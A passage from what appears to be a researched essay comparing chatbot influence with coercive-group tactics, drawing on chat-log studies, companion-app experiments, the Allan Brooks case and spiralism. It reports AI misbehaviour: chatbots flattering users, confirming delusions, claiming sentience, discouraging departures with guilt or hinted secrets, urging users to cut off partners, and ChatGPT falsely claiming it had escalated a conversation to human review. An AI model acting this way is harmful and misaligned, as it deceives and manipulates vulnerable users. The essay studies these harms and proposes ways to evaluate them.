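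- The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the European Commission's guidelines, the word "purposefully" in the ban does not mean that a human has to intend the manipulation. But if the manipulative behaviour is incidental, the company can avoid the ban by taking suitable precautions against likely serious harm. The guidelines also recognise that psychological harm can build up over time, for example when a companion app makes its users emotionally dependent on it. The guidelines do not bind the courts (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

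National authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of analyses by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy think tank, describes enforcement as highly fragmented and the threshold for a breach as high and partly subjective. A woman who has lost her choir and her Sunday lunches may not have suffered "significant harm" in the legal sense. The man who wrongly came to believe that his brother was a thief would probably have no case until he acted on the belief.

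## Which patterns across many turns are manipulative

Laws on undue influence and coercive control let a court consider months of behaviour together, but they don't specify what an evaluator should look for in a chat log. Researchers, counsellors and former members have described many warning signs in coercive groups. Eight of these signs could plausibly appear in conversations with a chatbot: a hidden aim, intense early affection, commitments that grow, isolation from other people and sources, a special mission, a private vocabulary, treating doubt as a fault, and obstacles to leaving. Some overlap with Lifton's eight criteria of totalism. All eight have harmless counterparts, and for several the only evidence that they work is testimony from former members.

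### Two studies of real chat logs

Much of the evidence that chatbots do these things comes from two studies, which chose their conversations in opposite ways.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who had been through a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot build up a false belief together. Some volunteered their chat logs through a survey. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people whom AI has harmed emotionally, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had covered. One user had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, could not easily be processed, or showed no sign of delusion. Because they selected for delusion, the study cannot show how common such cases are.

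The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes (labels such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient"). A language model applied the codes to every message. On average across users, 15.5 per cent of a user's messages showed delusional thinking, and 21.2 per cent of the chatbot's messages claimed or implied that it was sentient. These averages give the same weight to a user with 125 messages as to one with 121,415.

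Some of the codes are much more reliable than others. For each code, the researchers checked twenty messages by hand. A majority of the researchers confirmed 13 of the 14 messages that the model had marked as claims of sentience, and 8 of the 12 it had marked as a user's delusional thinking. But they confirmed only 4 of the 13 it had marked as the chatbot giving grand significance to the user or their ideas. The study's figure for grand significance, 37.5 per cent of chatbot messages, is therefore probably much too high.

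Moore and colleagues also looked at which codes went with longer conversations. They compared messages at the same relative point in a conversation and counted how many more messages followed. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to run longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, claimed abilities it lacked, or told users that their ideas had great significance. These results do not show that the chatbot's words kept people talking, since someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot has their own reasons to continue the conversation.

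*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and outside researchers, used a broad sample instead. Claude models rated 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for whether they could distort users' beliefs or lead users to leave moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) counted as severe distortion of reality, where, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion. Moderate or severe problems of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

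Severe cases are rare in ordinary use, at least with Claude. But 0.076 per cent is a share of conversations, not of people. If severe conversations were spread randomly across users, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a one-in-five chance of at least one. The spread is almost certainly not random, because a few troubled users probably account for many of the severe conversations. The study could not link conversations by the same person, and it rated each one separately, so it could have missed a series of small requests like the companion chatbot's.

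The ratings are approximate too. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but there were only four levels. A conversation that a human rated "moderate" and Claude rated "severe" still counted as agreement.

### Hidden aims and early affection

A chatbot with a hidden aim might spend two weeks asking a woman how she sleeps and only then mention the supplements that its owner sells. Each question would seem considerate, but she would have answered differently, or not at all, if she had known why it was asking.

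Recruiters for the Unification Church hid who they were from David Molko and many others. These cases show that groups use this tactic, but not how many people would have accepted a dinner invitation if they had known who was inviting them. The closest experiments are on low-balling, in which someone gets a person to agree to something and then makes the terms worse. For example, a car dealer says there was a mistake in the price after the customer has agreed to buy. Burger and Caputo (2015) reviewed these experiments and found that the tactic generally works, though not in every study. But people who are low-balled learn the real terms within minutes, while a group or a chatbot might hide its aim for months.

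A chatbot's hidden aims are hard to find in a transcript because they can come from the company's instructions, which the user does not see. To find them, an evaluator would need those instructions, or many conversations that all drift towards the same product or opinion. A good maths tutor also hides where her questions are leading, so that the pupil can work out the answer, but she would explain what she was doing if he asked, and he would probably be happy to continue.

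Former members of cults call intense early affection "love bombing". The *BITE Model of Authoritarian Control Handout* (2024) states, without testing the claim, that undue influence often starts with it. The handout comes from Freedom of Mind, the organisation of Steven Hassan, a counsellor who once belonged to the Unification Church. Studies of recruitment to that church provide better evidence. In them, friendship often came before belief, but many guests who felt warmly towards the church still went home. Affection seems to give a group more time with people and a sympathetic hearing, but this falls far short of converting them. Experiments on flattery have had similar results. Randall Gordon's 1996 review of 69 studies found that flattery makes people like the flatterer, but does not necessarily get the flatterer what he wants.

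In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, an average of 65 per cent of the chatbot's messages praised or encouraged the user. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages. The study had no logs from contented users for comparison, so 65 per cent may have been normal for GPT-4o, the model most of these people were using, which OpenAI admitted had become too sycophantic.

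Users may also be encouraging the habit through their ratings. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. A company that trained its models on such ratings without correcting for this would reinforce the habit.

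A good nurse is also warm from the first minute, but she stays warm when a patient disagrees with her, and she still tells him if his wound is infected. To test a chatbot for the same qualities, an evaluator could have a simulated user show it a strong business plan and then a hopeless one, or disagree with it, and see whether its praise changes.

### Commitments that grow

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported an experiment in which Californian householders were asked to display a tiny road-safety sign. Two weeks later, about three-quarters of those who had agreed also agreed to have a huge, ugly one on their lawn, compared with about a sixth of the people who were asked only for the large sign. Psychologists call this use of a small request to win a larger one the foot-in-the-door technique. It is the best-tested of the eight patterns, but later studies have found much weaker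 effects.

*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis of the early experiments, found an average correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions. If half of all people would agree to the large request, this means roughly 58 per cent agree when a small request comes first and 42 per cent when it doesn't. That difference would be valuable to a company with millions of users, but it is far from control over anyone's will. The technique also worked only when the request was for a good cause, such as road safety. If that holds for chatbots, asking users to spend a little more of their evening chatting may not work as well as asking them for a little more help with a charity.

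The effect does not appear everywhere either. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (2020) reports on repeats of one of Freedman and Fraser's experiments in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked only in Ukraine, and people became less willing to comply over the following decade.

*When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) tested the foot-in-the-door technique, varying who made the second request and whether it came immediately or two days later. The technique worked except when the same person made the second request immediately. A chatbot is always the same requester, so its second request might work better after a couple of days, and an evaluation that makes all the requests in one sitting could miss the effect.

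It is not clear why agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, lists several possible reasons, including a wish to be consistent and a change in how people see themselves. Leon Festinger's related theory of cognitive dissonance predicts that people who freely act against their own opinion will change it to match what they did. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, tested this on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Some people were told they could refuse before writing an essay against their own view, others were given little choice about writing one, and the rest wrote about something neutral. Having a choice made no significant difference to people's opinions afterwards, but those who argued against their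 own view ended up closer to the essay's position than those who wrote a neutral essay.

So the theory did badly, but writing the essay still had an effect. A chatbot might increase the man's suspicion of his brother more by asking him to list everything his brother has ever done wrong than by reciting the same list to him.

Sharma and colleagues found little sign of growing commitments within single conversations. In most conversations where users handed decisions to Claude, their reliance stayed about the same as they returned for one message or decision after another. But in most conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, the problem grew, usually because the user built on what Claude had just confirmed. Neither finding rules out a slow increase over months.

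A physiotherapist also asks for a little more each week, but she explains the plan on the first day, and a patient who stops in week four keeps the movement he has regained. An evaluator can check whether a chatbot ever tells users where its requests are leading, and what happens when a user declines one.

### Isolation from other people and sources

Over a few weeks, a chatbot might tell a user that his sister is jealous, that his doctor is out of date and that the newspapers have their own agenda. Any of these claims might be true, but by the end the chatbot is the only source he still trusts.

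There is good experimental evidence that people conform less when even one other person dissents. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, but much less often if one other person in the room answered correctly. The research on religious movements is more mixed. Galanter's workshop guests were less likely to join if they had close ties to outsiders, but Nichiren Shoshu recruited people without cutting them off from anyone. Isolation probably matters most when an old friend could argue a member out of the group's beliefs.

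In some conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to "block them" after hearing only the user's side. In the logs from Moore and colleagues, the chatbot claimed in an average of 7.7 per cent of its messages that it understood or supported the user as nobody else did.

Isolation can have causes other than the chatbot. Among the people who relied most heavily on Claude, some dismissed their therapists and families as useless, and some avoided them even though Claude recommended turning to them. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved people who seemed to have no working support. Loneliness may well lead people to talk to a chatbot more, so a log in which friends gradually disappear does not by itself show that the chatbot drove them away.

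Cutting off contact is sometimes good advice. An adviser at a domestic violence charity may urge a woman to leave her husband and not answer his calls. But the adviser warns her about one man, for reasons the adviser can state, and also puts her in touch with a refuge, a solicitor and perhaps her mother. An evaluator could count the people and sources that a chatbot recommends and those it discredits, and see which number grows as the conversation goes on.

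### Missions, private language and doubt

A special mission usually starts with a compliment. The chatbot calls a user's idea interesting, then says experts have overlooked it, and later tells him the world needs to hear it. A mission may help explain why members of the Unification Church worked so hard for the church, but they also had close friends there and slept very little, so it is hard to say how much the mission contributed. The Freedom of Mind handout lists elite status among the promises that draw recruits in, but this is again only an assertion.

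The worst chatbot cases often involve a mission. Nine of the 19 logs in Moore and colleagues' study involved a new pseudoscientific theory. One user believed they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another thought they had found a way to see into the future, and the chatbot flattered them for deciding to notify space agencies. The best-known example is Allan Brooks, a Canadian who became convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. In a much broader sample, Sharma and colleagues found similar conversations in which Claude replied "CONFIRMED" to people who said they were prophets or gods.

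A doctoral supervisor may also tell a student that her result is important and that she should drop everything else to work on it, but the supervisor then sends it to referees who are free to reject it. A chatbot that encourages someone's discovery should likewise urge them to have an independent expert look for mistakes, and should accept the expert's answer.

Private vocabulary can build up without anyone planning it. In one log, a user invented a greeting, "the wave is fleeting", to check that they were still talking to the same chatbot, and the conversations became increasingly ritualised. Another user had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another, so each began with language from the previous ones already in the context. On average, about 42 per cent of the chatbot's messages in these logs had mystical or pseudoscientific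 themes, with words such as "resonance", "spiral" and "lattice".

Lifton thought that a group's stock phrases stop people from thinking, but he relied on the accounts of former prisoners and students. People may just as easily pick up the vocabulary because they already believe. Every profession and most families have private words too. A cardiologist can explain "atrial fibrillation" to a patient in plain English, and the term does not settle an argument about treatment. There is more reason to worry if a user cannot restate a belief without the special words, or if using one of them ends the discussion. Interviewers could ask users to explain their beliefs to a stranger, which evaluators cannot do with a transcript alone.

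When Charles Vincent questioned Communist doctrine, his cellmates treated the question as a fault in him. Chatbots in the published cases tend to respond more gently. Users asked Claude "am I crazy?", and it reassured them that they were not, treating a doubt worth taking seriously as a worry to soothe. GPT-4o and similar models sometimes explained away the evidence instead. One user brought articles and other people's accounts that cast doubt on the chatbot's claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

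It is unclear how common this is. The language model marked an average of 2.7 per cent of chatbot messages as dismissing counterevidence, but most of the researchers found no examples in the twenty messages they checked for this code. There also seems to be no experiment on how treating a person's doubts as a failing affects their beliefs.

Telling people to ignore their doubts can be kind. A driving instructor may tell a nervous learner that her fear of the motorway is only nerves. A scientist may reasonably say that one failed experiment does not disprove a theory. The important question is whether anything could count against the belief. The instructor would change her mind if the learner kept drifting out of her lane, and the scientist should be able to say how many failures would be too many. An evaluator can have a simulated user ask the chatbot what would prove the belief wrong, supply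 that evidence ten turns later, and see how the chatbot responds.

### Making it hard to leave

Some companion apps try to stop people leaving when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that people said goodbye in between 11 and 23 per cent of conversations on three chatbots, and more often in long conversations.

The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with a companion and say goodbye, 200 times on each app, and recorded the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies were manipulative by their definition. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies,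 so a companion app can evidently work without them. The paper's abstract describes the 1,200 goodbyes as "real farewells", although the users were simulated.

The most common manipulative reply suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others made the user feel guilty ("I exist solely for you"), hinted at a secret, or described the character grabbing the user's arm. The user had sent only a few messages, so a long relationship did not cause these replies.

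To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. The companion randomly gave either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. People who got the polite farewell stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average, while those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite one. The hint of a secret made people curious, and other replies made some of them angry enough to answer back, but they did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In the continued conversations that the researchers read, three-quarters of people said again that they wanted to leave.

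In a second experiment, the hint of a secret worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. In a third, people read one of the exchanges and said what they thought of the app. The guilt trip and the grab by the arm made them more inclined to stop using it, but the hint of a secret did not. So the reply that kept people longest was also one of the least likely to put them off. This fits Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation works best when people do not notice it.

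These experiments are the strongest evidence for any of the eight patterns, but they measured a small effect. An extra minute and a half is very different from the exit costs Zablocki described. There are hints of such costs with chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues mention that when Replika removed its erotic role-play, users reacted with something like grief. Several people in Moore and colleagues' study feared that a company would erase "their" chatbot. Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot's own behaviour raises these costs over months.

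A dinner host who says "so soon?" out of politeness stops when the guests reach for their coats. To test whether a chatbot also stops, an evaluator can have a simulated user say goodbye two or three times and count how often the chatbot tries to prolong the conversation. This is worth doing after a hundred turns as well as after four.

### Checklists for judging groups

Several researchers have turned lists like this into formal checklists. The best known is Hassan's BITE model, named for the control of behaviour, information, thought and emotions. Freedom of Mind's *BITE model* (2023) says that groups need not use every method, but that some are universal, such as deceiving people, teaching them to distrust critics and making them afraid to leave.

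Hassan published the model decades before he ran the first statistical test of it, in his doctoral dissertation. *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (Hassan, 2021) reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, meaning that people who said yes to one item tended to say yes to the others. The answers also reduced to a single factor, which Hassan calls authoritarian control. *Putting the New Framework into Practice* (Psychiatric Times, 2022) describes the same result as the four components reducing to nearly one.

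A questionnaire can have a high alpha, meaning that its items are consistent with each other, and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a woman left a strict church in anger and now thinks badly of everything about it. She may say yes to almost every item, while a man who left the same church on good terms says no. Answers like theirs would produce a high alpha and a single factor, but the factor would measure how people feel about the church. The single factor also counts against the model's structure, because it gives no statistical reason to treat information control and emotional control as separate.

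Who answers the questions therefore matters a great deal. Hassan (2018), in *Jehovah's Witnesses and The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control*, found in an online survey with more than 700 respondents that former Mormons and Jehovah's Witnesses reported many of the behaviours on his list. A convincing test would also include current members, former members who had simply lost interest, and people from demanding institutions that most of us accept, such as monasteries and armies, and would check whether high scores predicted harm.

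The Group Psychological Abuse Scale has a similar weakness because William Chambers, Michael Langone and two colleagues based it on the answers of 308 former members of 101 groups. Published in 1994, it has 28 statements in four clusters: compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency. In 2017, a Spanish team led by Omar Saldaña published the Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale, which also relied on people who already considered themselves victims of a group.

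Sceptics object more broadly that many of the items describe ordinary strict religion, so an assessor using a checklist may mistake strictness for abuse. Barker and other scholars made this objection to Margaret Singer's list of techniques in the Molko case. Hassan answers that assessors should use BITE together with his "Influence Continuum", which runs from healthy influence to destructive control. That is sensible, but the assessor still has to decide where a group belongs on the continuum, and the checklist was supposed to help with that decision.

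None of these scales was designed for transcripts. People fill them in to report what a group did to them, and many items cover sleep, money and where they lived, which a chatbot seldom controls. The items may still be a useful source of questions for interviews with long-term users. Combining the patterns into a "cult score" for a chatbot would be a mistake because the evidence for them differs so much, so it is better to report each one separately.

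The table rates how good the evidence is that each pattern changes what people believe or do, how good the evidence is that chatbots show it, and how easily an evaluator could find it in a transcript. The ratings are judgements.

| Pattern | Evidence that it works | Evidence that chatbots do it | Ease of detection in a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim | Moderate: experiments on low-balling, which last minutes | Weak for ordinary commercial chatbots | Hard, because the aim is usually outside the transcript |
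| Intense early affection | Moderate for liking and staying, weak for belief | Strong | Easy to find the praise, harder to tell whether the user deserved it |
| Commitments that grow | Moderate: many experiments, with a small and unreliable effect | Weak: false beliefs often grow within a conversation, but delegated decisions mostly do not | Moderate, if the evaluator has the whole sequence |
| Isolation from people and sources | Moderate: experiments on dissent, mixed results from religious movements | Moderate | Moderate, because the advice is visible but the other side of the story is not |
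| Special mission | Weak: accounts of particular groups | Moderate: vivid cases, but unreliable counts | Moderate for extreme claims, hard for milder ones |
| Private vocabulary | Weak: interviews | Moderate | Easy to find the words, hard to tell whether they stop people thinking |
| Treating doubt as a fault | Weak: interviews | Weak: a few clear cases | Hard, because the researchers' check of twenty messages confirmed no examples |
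| Making it hard to leave | Strong over a few minutes, untested over months | Strong for several companion apps | Easy when the user says goodbye |

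## How a chatbot differs from a coercive group

Chatbots and coercive groups can both flatter people, give them a mission and turn them against their families. Some people who compare the two go further and argue roughly as follows:

1. Coercive groups change what people believe and do by controlling their relationships and information.
2. A chatbot can do some of this to one user.
3. We should therefore expect chatbots to cause similar harm.

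The first premise is partly true. Chinese prisons and the Unification Church made few lasting converts, but both changed how some people lived, at least for a time. The second premise is also partly true. Chatbots have told users that their partners are toxic or that nobody else understands them, but a chatbot can't stop a user from calling family.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if the features that chatbots share with coercive groups are the ones that cause the harm. A chatbot may lack something essential, such as physical confinement, or it may have another feature that makes up for the lack.

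The psychiatrist Tom Pollak (2026) argues for the comparison and is open about how much of it is speculation. He describes a user and a chatbot who no longer check their ideas against anyone else's as "a bubble of two", and expects thousands of tiny private faiths to form this way. He writes that people used to wait months in an ashram to see their guru, but will soon be able to spend all day with an AI version of one.

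### No locked door and no fellow members

A chatbot user can close the app and go to work, whereas Charles Vincent could not leave his cell and David Molko was on a farm a few hours' drive from San Francisco. This difference counts heavily against the analogy, because nobody knows how much of the change in the prisoners was due to threats and exhaustion. Users who dislike a chatbot's persona can also give it new instructions or start a fresh conversation, as Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) note in *Technological folie à deux*, but Vincent had no such control over his cellmates.

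Constant availability gives a chatbot more opportunity to influence someone than a coercive group has. Workshop guests had to sleep, travel home and go back to their jobs, and their hosts could not follow them. A user can talk to a chatbot on the bus or at three in the morning, and if its memory is on, it can bring up a suspicion that the user had half forgotten.

A group also puts a person under pressure from several people at once. Vincent had eight cellmates telling him he was a spy, whereas most people talk to one chatbot at a time. The closest test of group pressure from AI is *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), an experiment in which people discussed issues with one, three or five AI agents. People who faced five agents felt significantly more pressure to conform than those who faced one. So did people who faced three agents that disagreed with them. In written answers, one person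 (3 per cent) in the one-agent group mentioned feeling pressured, compared with four (12 per cent) in the three-agent group and six (20 per cent) in the five-agent group. Some said they felt left out of the discussion.

Six people out of about thirty is not many, and feeling pressured is not the same as changing one's mind, though some participants gave the pressure as a reason for changing theirs. Still, software seems able to produce a weak form of group pressure. A company could sell a group of AI friends who agree with one another. If they all ran on the same model, their agreement would be worth little more than one opinion, but the user might feel it was worth more.

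Chatbot users have no fellow members, so they also lack a safeguard that recruits to a religious movement have. Recruits may start to have doubts when they see other members get tired, quarrel and leave.

### Allan Brooks's month with ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, a Canadian, had used ChatGPT for ordinary questions for a couple of years before he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). His delusional spiral in May 2025 lasted nearly a month. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed the transcripts, which contain more than a million words, with Brooks's permission.

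Adler (2025) recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT told Brooks the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet. ChatGPT treated signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the National Security Agency about the weaknesses.

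Eventually Brooks realised that none of this was true, and he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". When he asked whether that was true, it said it had raised the alarm manually. A few hours later it told him the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do any of these things.

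Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the psychological harm he had suffered. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. After he protested, he got a general message about chatbots making mistakes.

In some ways, Brooks's experience resembles a recruit's. He received extravagant praise, an urgent mission, and a reason to think he knew something the authorities didn't. But the ending is unlike anything in the accounts of prisoners or converts. Vincent's cellmates defended the doctrine when he questioned it, but when Brooks turned against the story, ChatGPT took his side and invented a new story in which it was helping him to complain. A tendency to go along with the user explains both halves of the conversation better than any aim of keeping him under its influence.

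When Adler used OpenAI's own safety tools to examine the Brooks transcript, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages, so someone could have noticed the problem. A commune keeps no such record for outsiders to check, so a chatbot company has a chance to intervene that a Moonie's parents never had. We cannot tell from the transcript what Brooks would have believed that May if ChatGPT had been less agreeable.

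### Spiralism, a movement without a founder

In 2025 some chatbot users began posting about "the Spiral", which they connected with consciousness, hidden knowledge and rights for AI. Adele Lopez, a software engineer, called these beliefs spiralism. She read hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand, and describes a typical course of events in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025).

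In April a user reports having "awakened" a persona in ChatGPT. In May the user posts the persona's manifesto about its own consciousness, and the two start to present themselves as a pair. By June they have a project, such as an online forum, a campaign for AI rights, or a "seed", which is a prompt meant to awaken a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. By July the chatbot writes nearly everything on the account, and users copy messages back and forth so that their personas can talk to each other. Lopez warns that the timing varied and the stages did not always come in this order.

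Spiralism comes closer to a religious movement than Brooks's case does, because it had shared doctrines, a special vocabulary and people trying to make converts. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*, summarising a Rolling Stone article, describes believers working together on Reddit and Discord.

Spiralism had few followers, though. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge, gives Lopez's estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025 and calls the number uncertain. ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users around then, or roughly 70,000 for every known case. The count would miss people who told nobody about their awakened chatbot. Brinsa's *A Religion With No Church* (2026), also based on The Verge's reporting, notes that many spiralist posts got little or no response. Some of the writers seemed to be writing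 for the training data of future models more than for other people.

Posts dropped sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Interest might have faded anyway, but a movement whose members sustained one another's faith would probably have depended less on one product. Lopez said that about half the accounts she first recorded were still active and devoted to the subject. The Unification Church retained a smaller share of its workshop guests, but Lopez started with people who were already posting, and posting takes much less effort than selling flowers all day.

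No founder seems to have planned any of this. Lopez got similar behaviour from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before spiralism appeared, so it cannot have learned the behaviour from spiralists' posts. Pollak thinks such themes come partly from the myths and science fiction in the training data, partly from what users bring, and partly from the exchange between user and model. People also helped to spread the themes. In the few transcripts Lopez found, users had often begun with somebody else's seed, and about half the seeds she tried on a later version of ChatGPT produced the right sort of persona.

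Lopez calls most of these personas parasitic because they feed users' false beliefs, though she thinks psychosis is the exception and some cases are harmless. A commenter on her post objected that she treated believers as carriers of an infection without asking what they believed. Someone who thinks a conscious being is trapped and suffering has an ordinary reason to help it. Lopez agreed that many believers were altruistic, but thought the chatbots had also encouraged their sense of importance. Sociologists made much the same objection when Margaret Singer described converts as victims of a technique. Both accounts could be true of the same person, whether a convert or a chatbot user.

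### How agreement strengthens a belief

The Unification Church taught every guest the same doctrine. In a delusional spiral, the belief often starts with the user, and the chatbot elaborates it. This weakens the analogy, since the user might have gone on believing it without the chatbot. But the user also has less reason to resist than a prisoner undergoing thought reform did, because few people react against their own ideas.

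In *Nature Mental Health*, Dohnány and colleagues describe this process as a feedback loop. A user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot, trained to give replies that people like, supports it. The user becomes more confident and says so in the next message. That message becomes part of the chatbot's context, so its next reply goes further. The article's title includes *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

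To illustrate the loop, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, with GPT-4o-mini playing both sides. The simulated users started with different levels of paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six personas, some of which encouraged paranoia while others asked questions. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that a chatbot can be drawn into a user's fears, but a language model told to act paranoid is poor evidence of how a frightened person would respond. The researchers acknowledge this, and say that much of their proposal is speculative and that they do not know how common such loops are. Two of the researchers work in British mental health clinics and have seen similar patterns in patients with early psychosis or mania.

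*The Dynamics of Delusion* looks for the loop in the chat logs of the 19 people whose spirals Moore and colleagues had studied. In its statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion makes further such messages more likely, and this effect fades as the conversation continues. A version of the model in which the chatbot influences the user fitted the logs much better than one in which it only echoes the user.

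By the model's estimates, a user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but more than three-quarters of that effect was gone one reply later. The chatbot's effect on the user started out weaker but faded more slowly, so it was the larger of the two after about two messages. This difference has limited importance, because by the time the two effects are equal, each raises the odds of another delusional message by only about a fifth. Larger effects can build up when such messages come close together. The user and the chatbot each influenced their own later messages for longer than they influenced each other's, and the chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest of all on average. A chatbot's earlier replies are part of its context, so once it has called a discovery historic, it tends to continue in the same way.

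These results show which messages tended to come before others, but not that the earlier messages caused the later ones. A week without sleep could make a user's messages more delusional for several days, and the chatbot's messages would then become more delusional too. A language model assigned the labels, and its labels for users' messages were about as unreliable as those in Moore and colleagues' study.

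A simple calculation shows how agreement can mislead someone who reasons carefully. Suppose the man who suspects his brother is at first 5 per cent sure that his brother stole from their mother's estate, which means odds of 1 to 19. He treats each agreeing reply as weak evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, meaning he thinks the chatbot is 1.3 times as likely to agree with him if his brother is guilty as if he is innocent (say, 65 per cent of the time rather than 50). Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, he should multiply his odds by 1.3 after each reply.

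| Agreeing replies | Odds of guilt | His belief that his brother is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 to 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.2 to 1 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1 | 42% |
| 15 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 20 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

No single reply changes his confidence by more than seven percentage points. But if the chatbot would have agreed with him whether or not his brother was guilty, its agreement is not evidence. The correct likelihood ratio is 1, and he should still be 5 per cent sure however many replies he gets.

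Even if the chatbot's first reply depended on the facts, the next nineteen might only repeat it. The user would then be counting one piece of evidence twenty times, when he should be just over 6 per cent sure. A recruit who hears a doctrine from thirty members makes the same mistake if he counts each of them as separate evidence when all thirty learned it from one leader.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models such a conversation more fully. Its imaginary user applies Bayes' rule perfectly and starts out undecided on a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, she states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and tells her about one. An impartial chatbot chooses at random, while a sycophantic one chooses whatever best supports what she just said and makes something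 up if necessary.

Researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened in about half the conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, it happened significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot.

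The simulated chatbot only supports the user's latest opinion, without trying to convince her of anything in particular. She becomes falsely certain as a side effect, so the absence of a leader with a plan does not rule out this kind of harm.

Chandra and colleagues also use the model to test two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduces spirals but doesn't eliminate them, because it can still select facts that support the simulated user's view. Spirals become much rarer if she knows that the chatbot may be flattering her. She then notices heavy sycophancy and discounts what she hears, but moderate sycophancy can still mislead her. Flattery that uses only true facts is especially hard for her to detect. Chandra and colleagues report that Brooks came to suspect ChatGPT of flattering him, but his spiral continued.

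The model's imaginary user has no friends, newspapers or doctor, and learns about the question only from the chatbot. Coercive groups have to work hard to isolate people this much. The model proves that a careful reasoner can be misled in this way, but such errors would probably be less common for someone who also discussed the question with a friend or relative.

A leader could still give a chatbot a plan. Pollak expects gurus to release chatbots modelled on themselves, and thinks something like this has already happened with the Architect, a chatbot linked to the spiritual influencer Robert Grant. Such a chatbot could teach one doctrine to thousands of people while adapting its approach to each. Several of the differences between chatbots and coercive groups would then disappear.

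### Who is vulnerable

Barker found that the workshop guests who seemed most vulnerable tended not to join the Unification Church. That may be partly because communal life was demanding and members saw little value in recruits who could not cope with it. A chatbot makes no such demands and answers everyone, so we should not expect the same pattern among its users.

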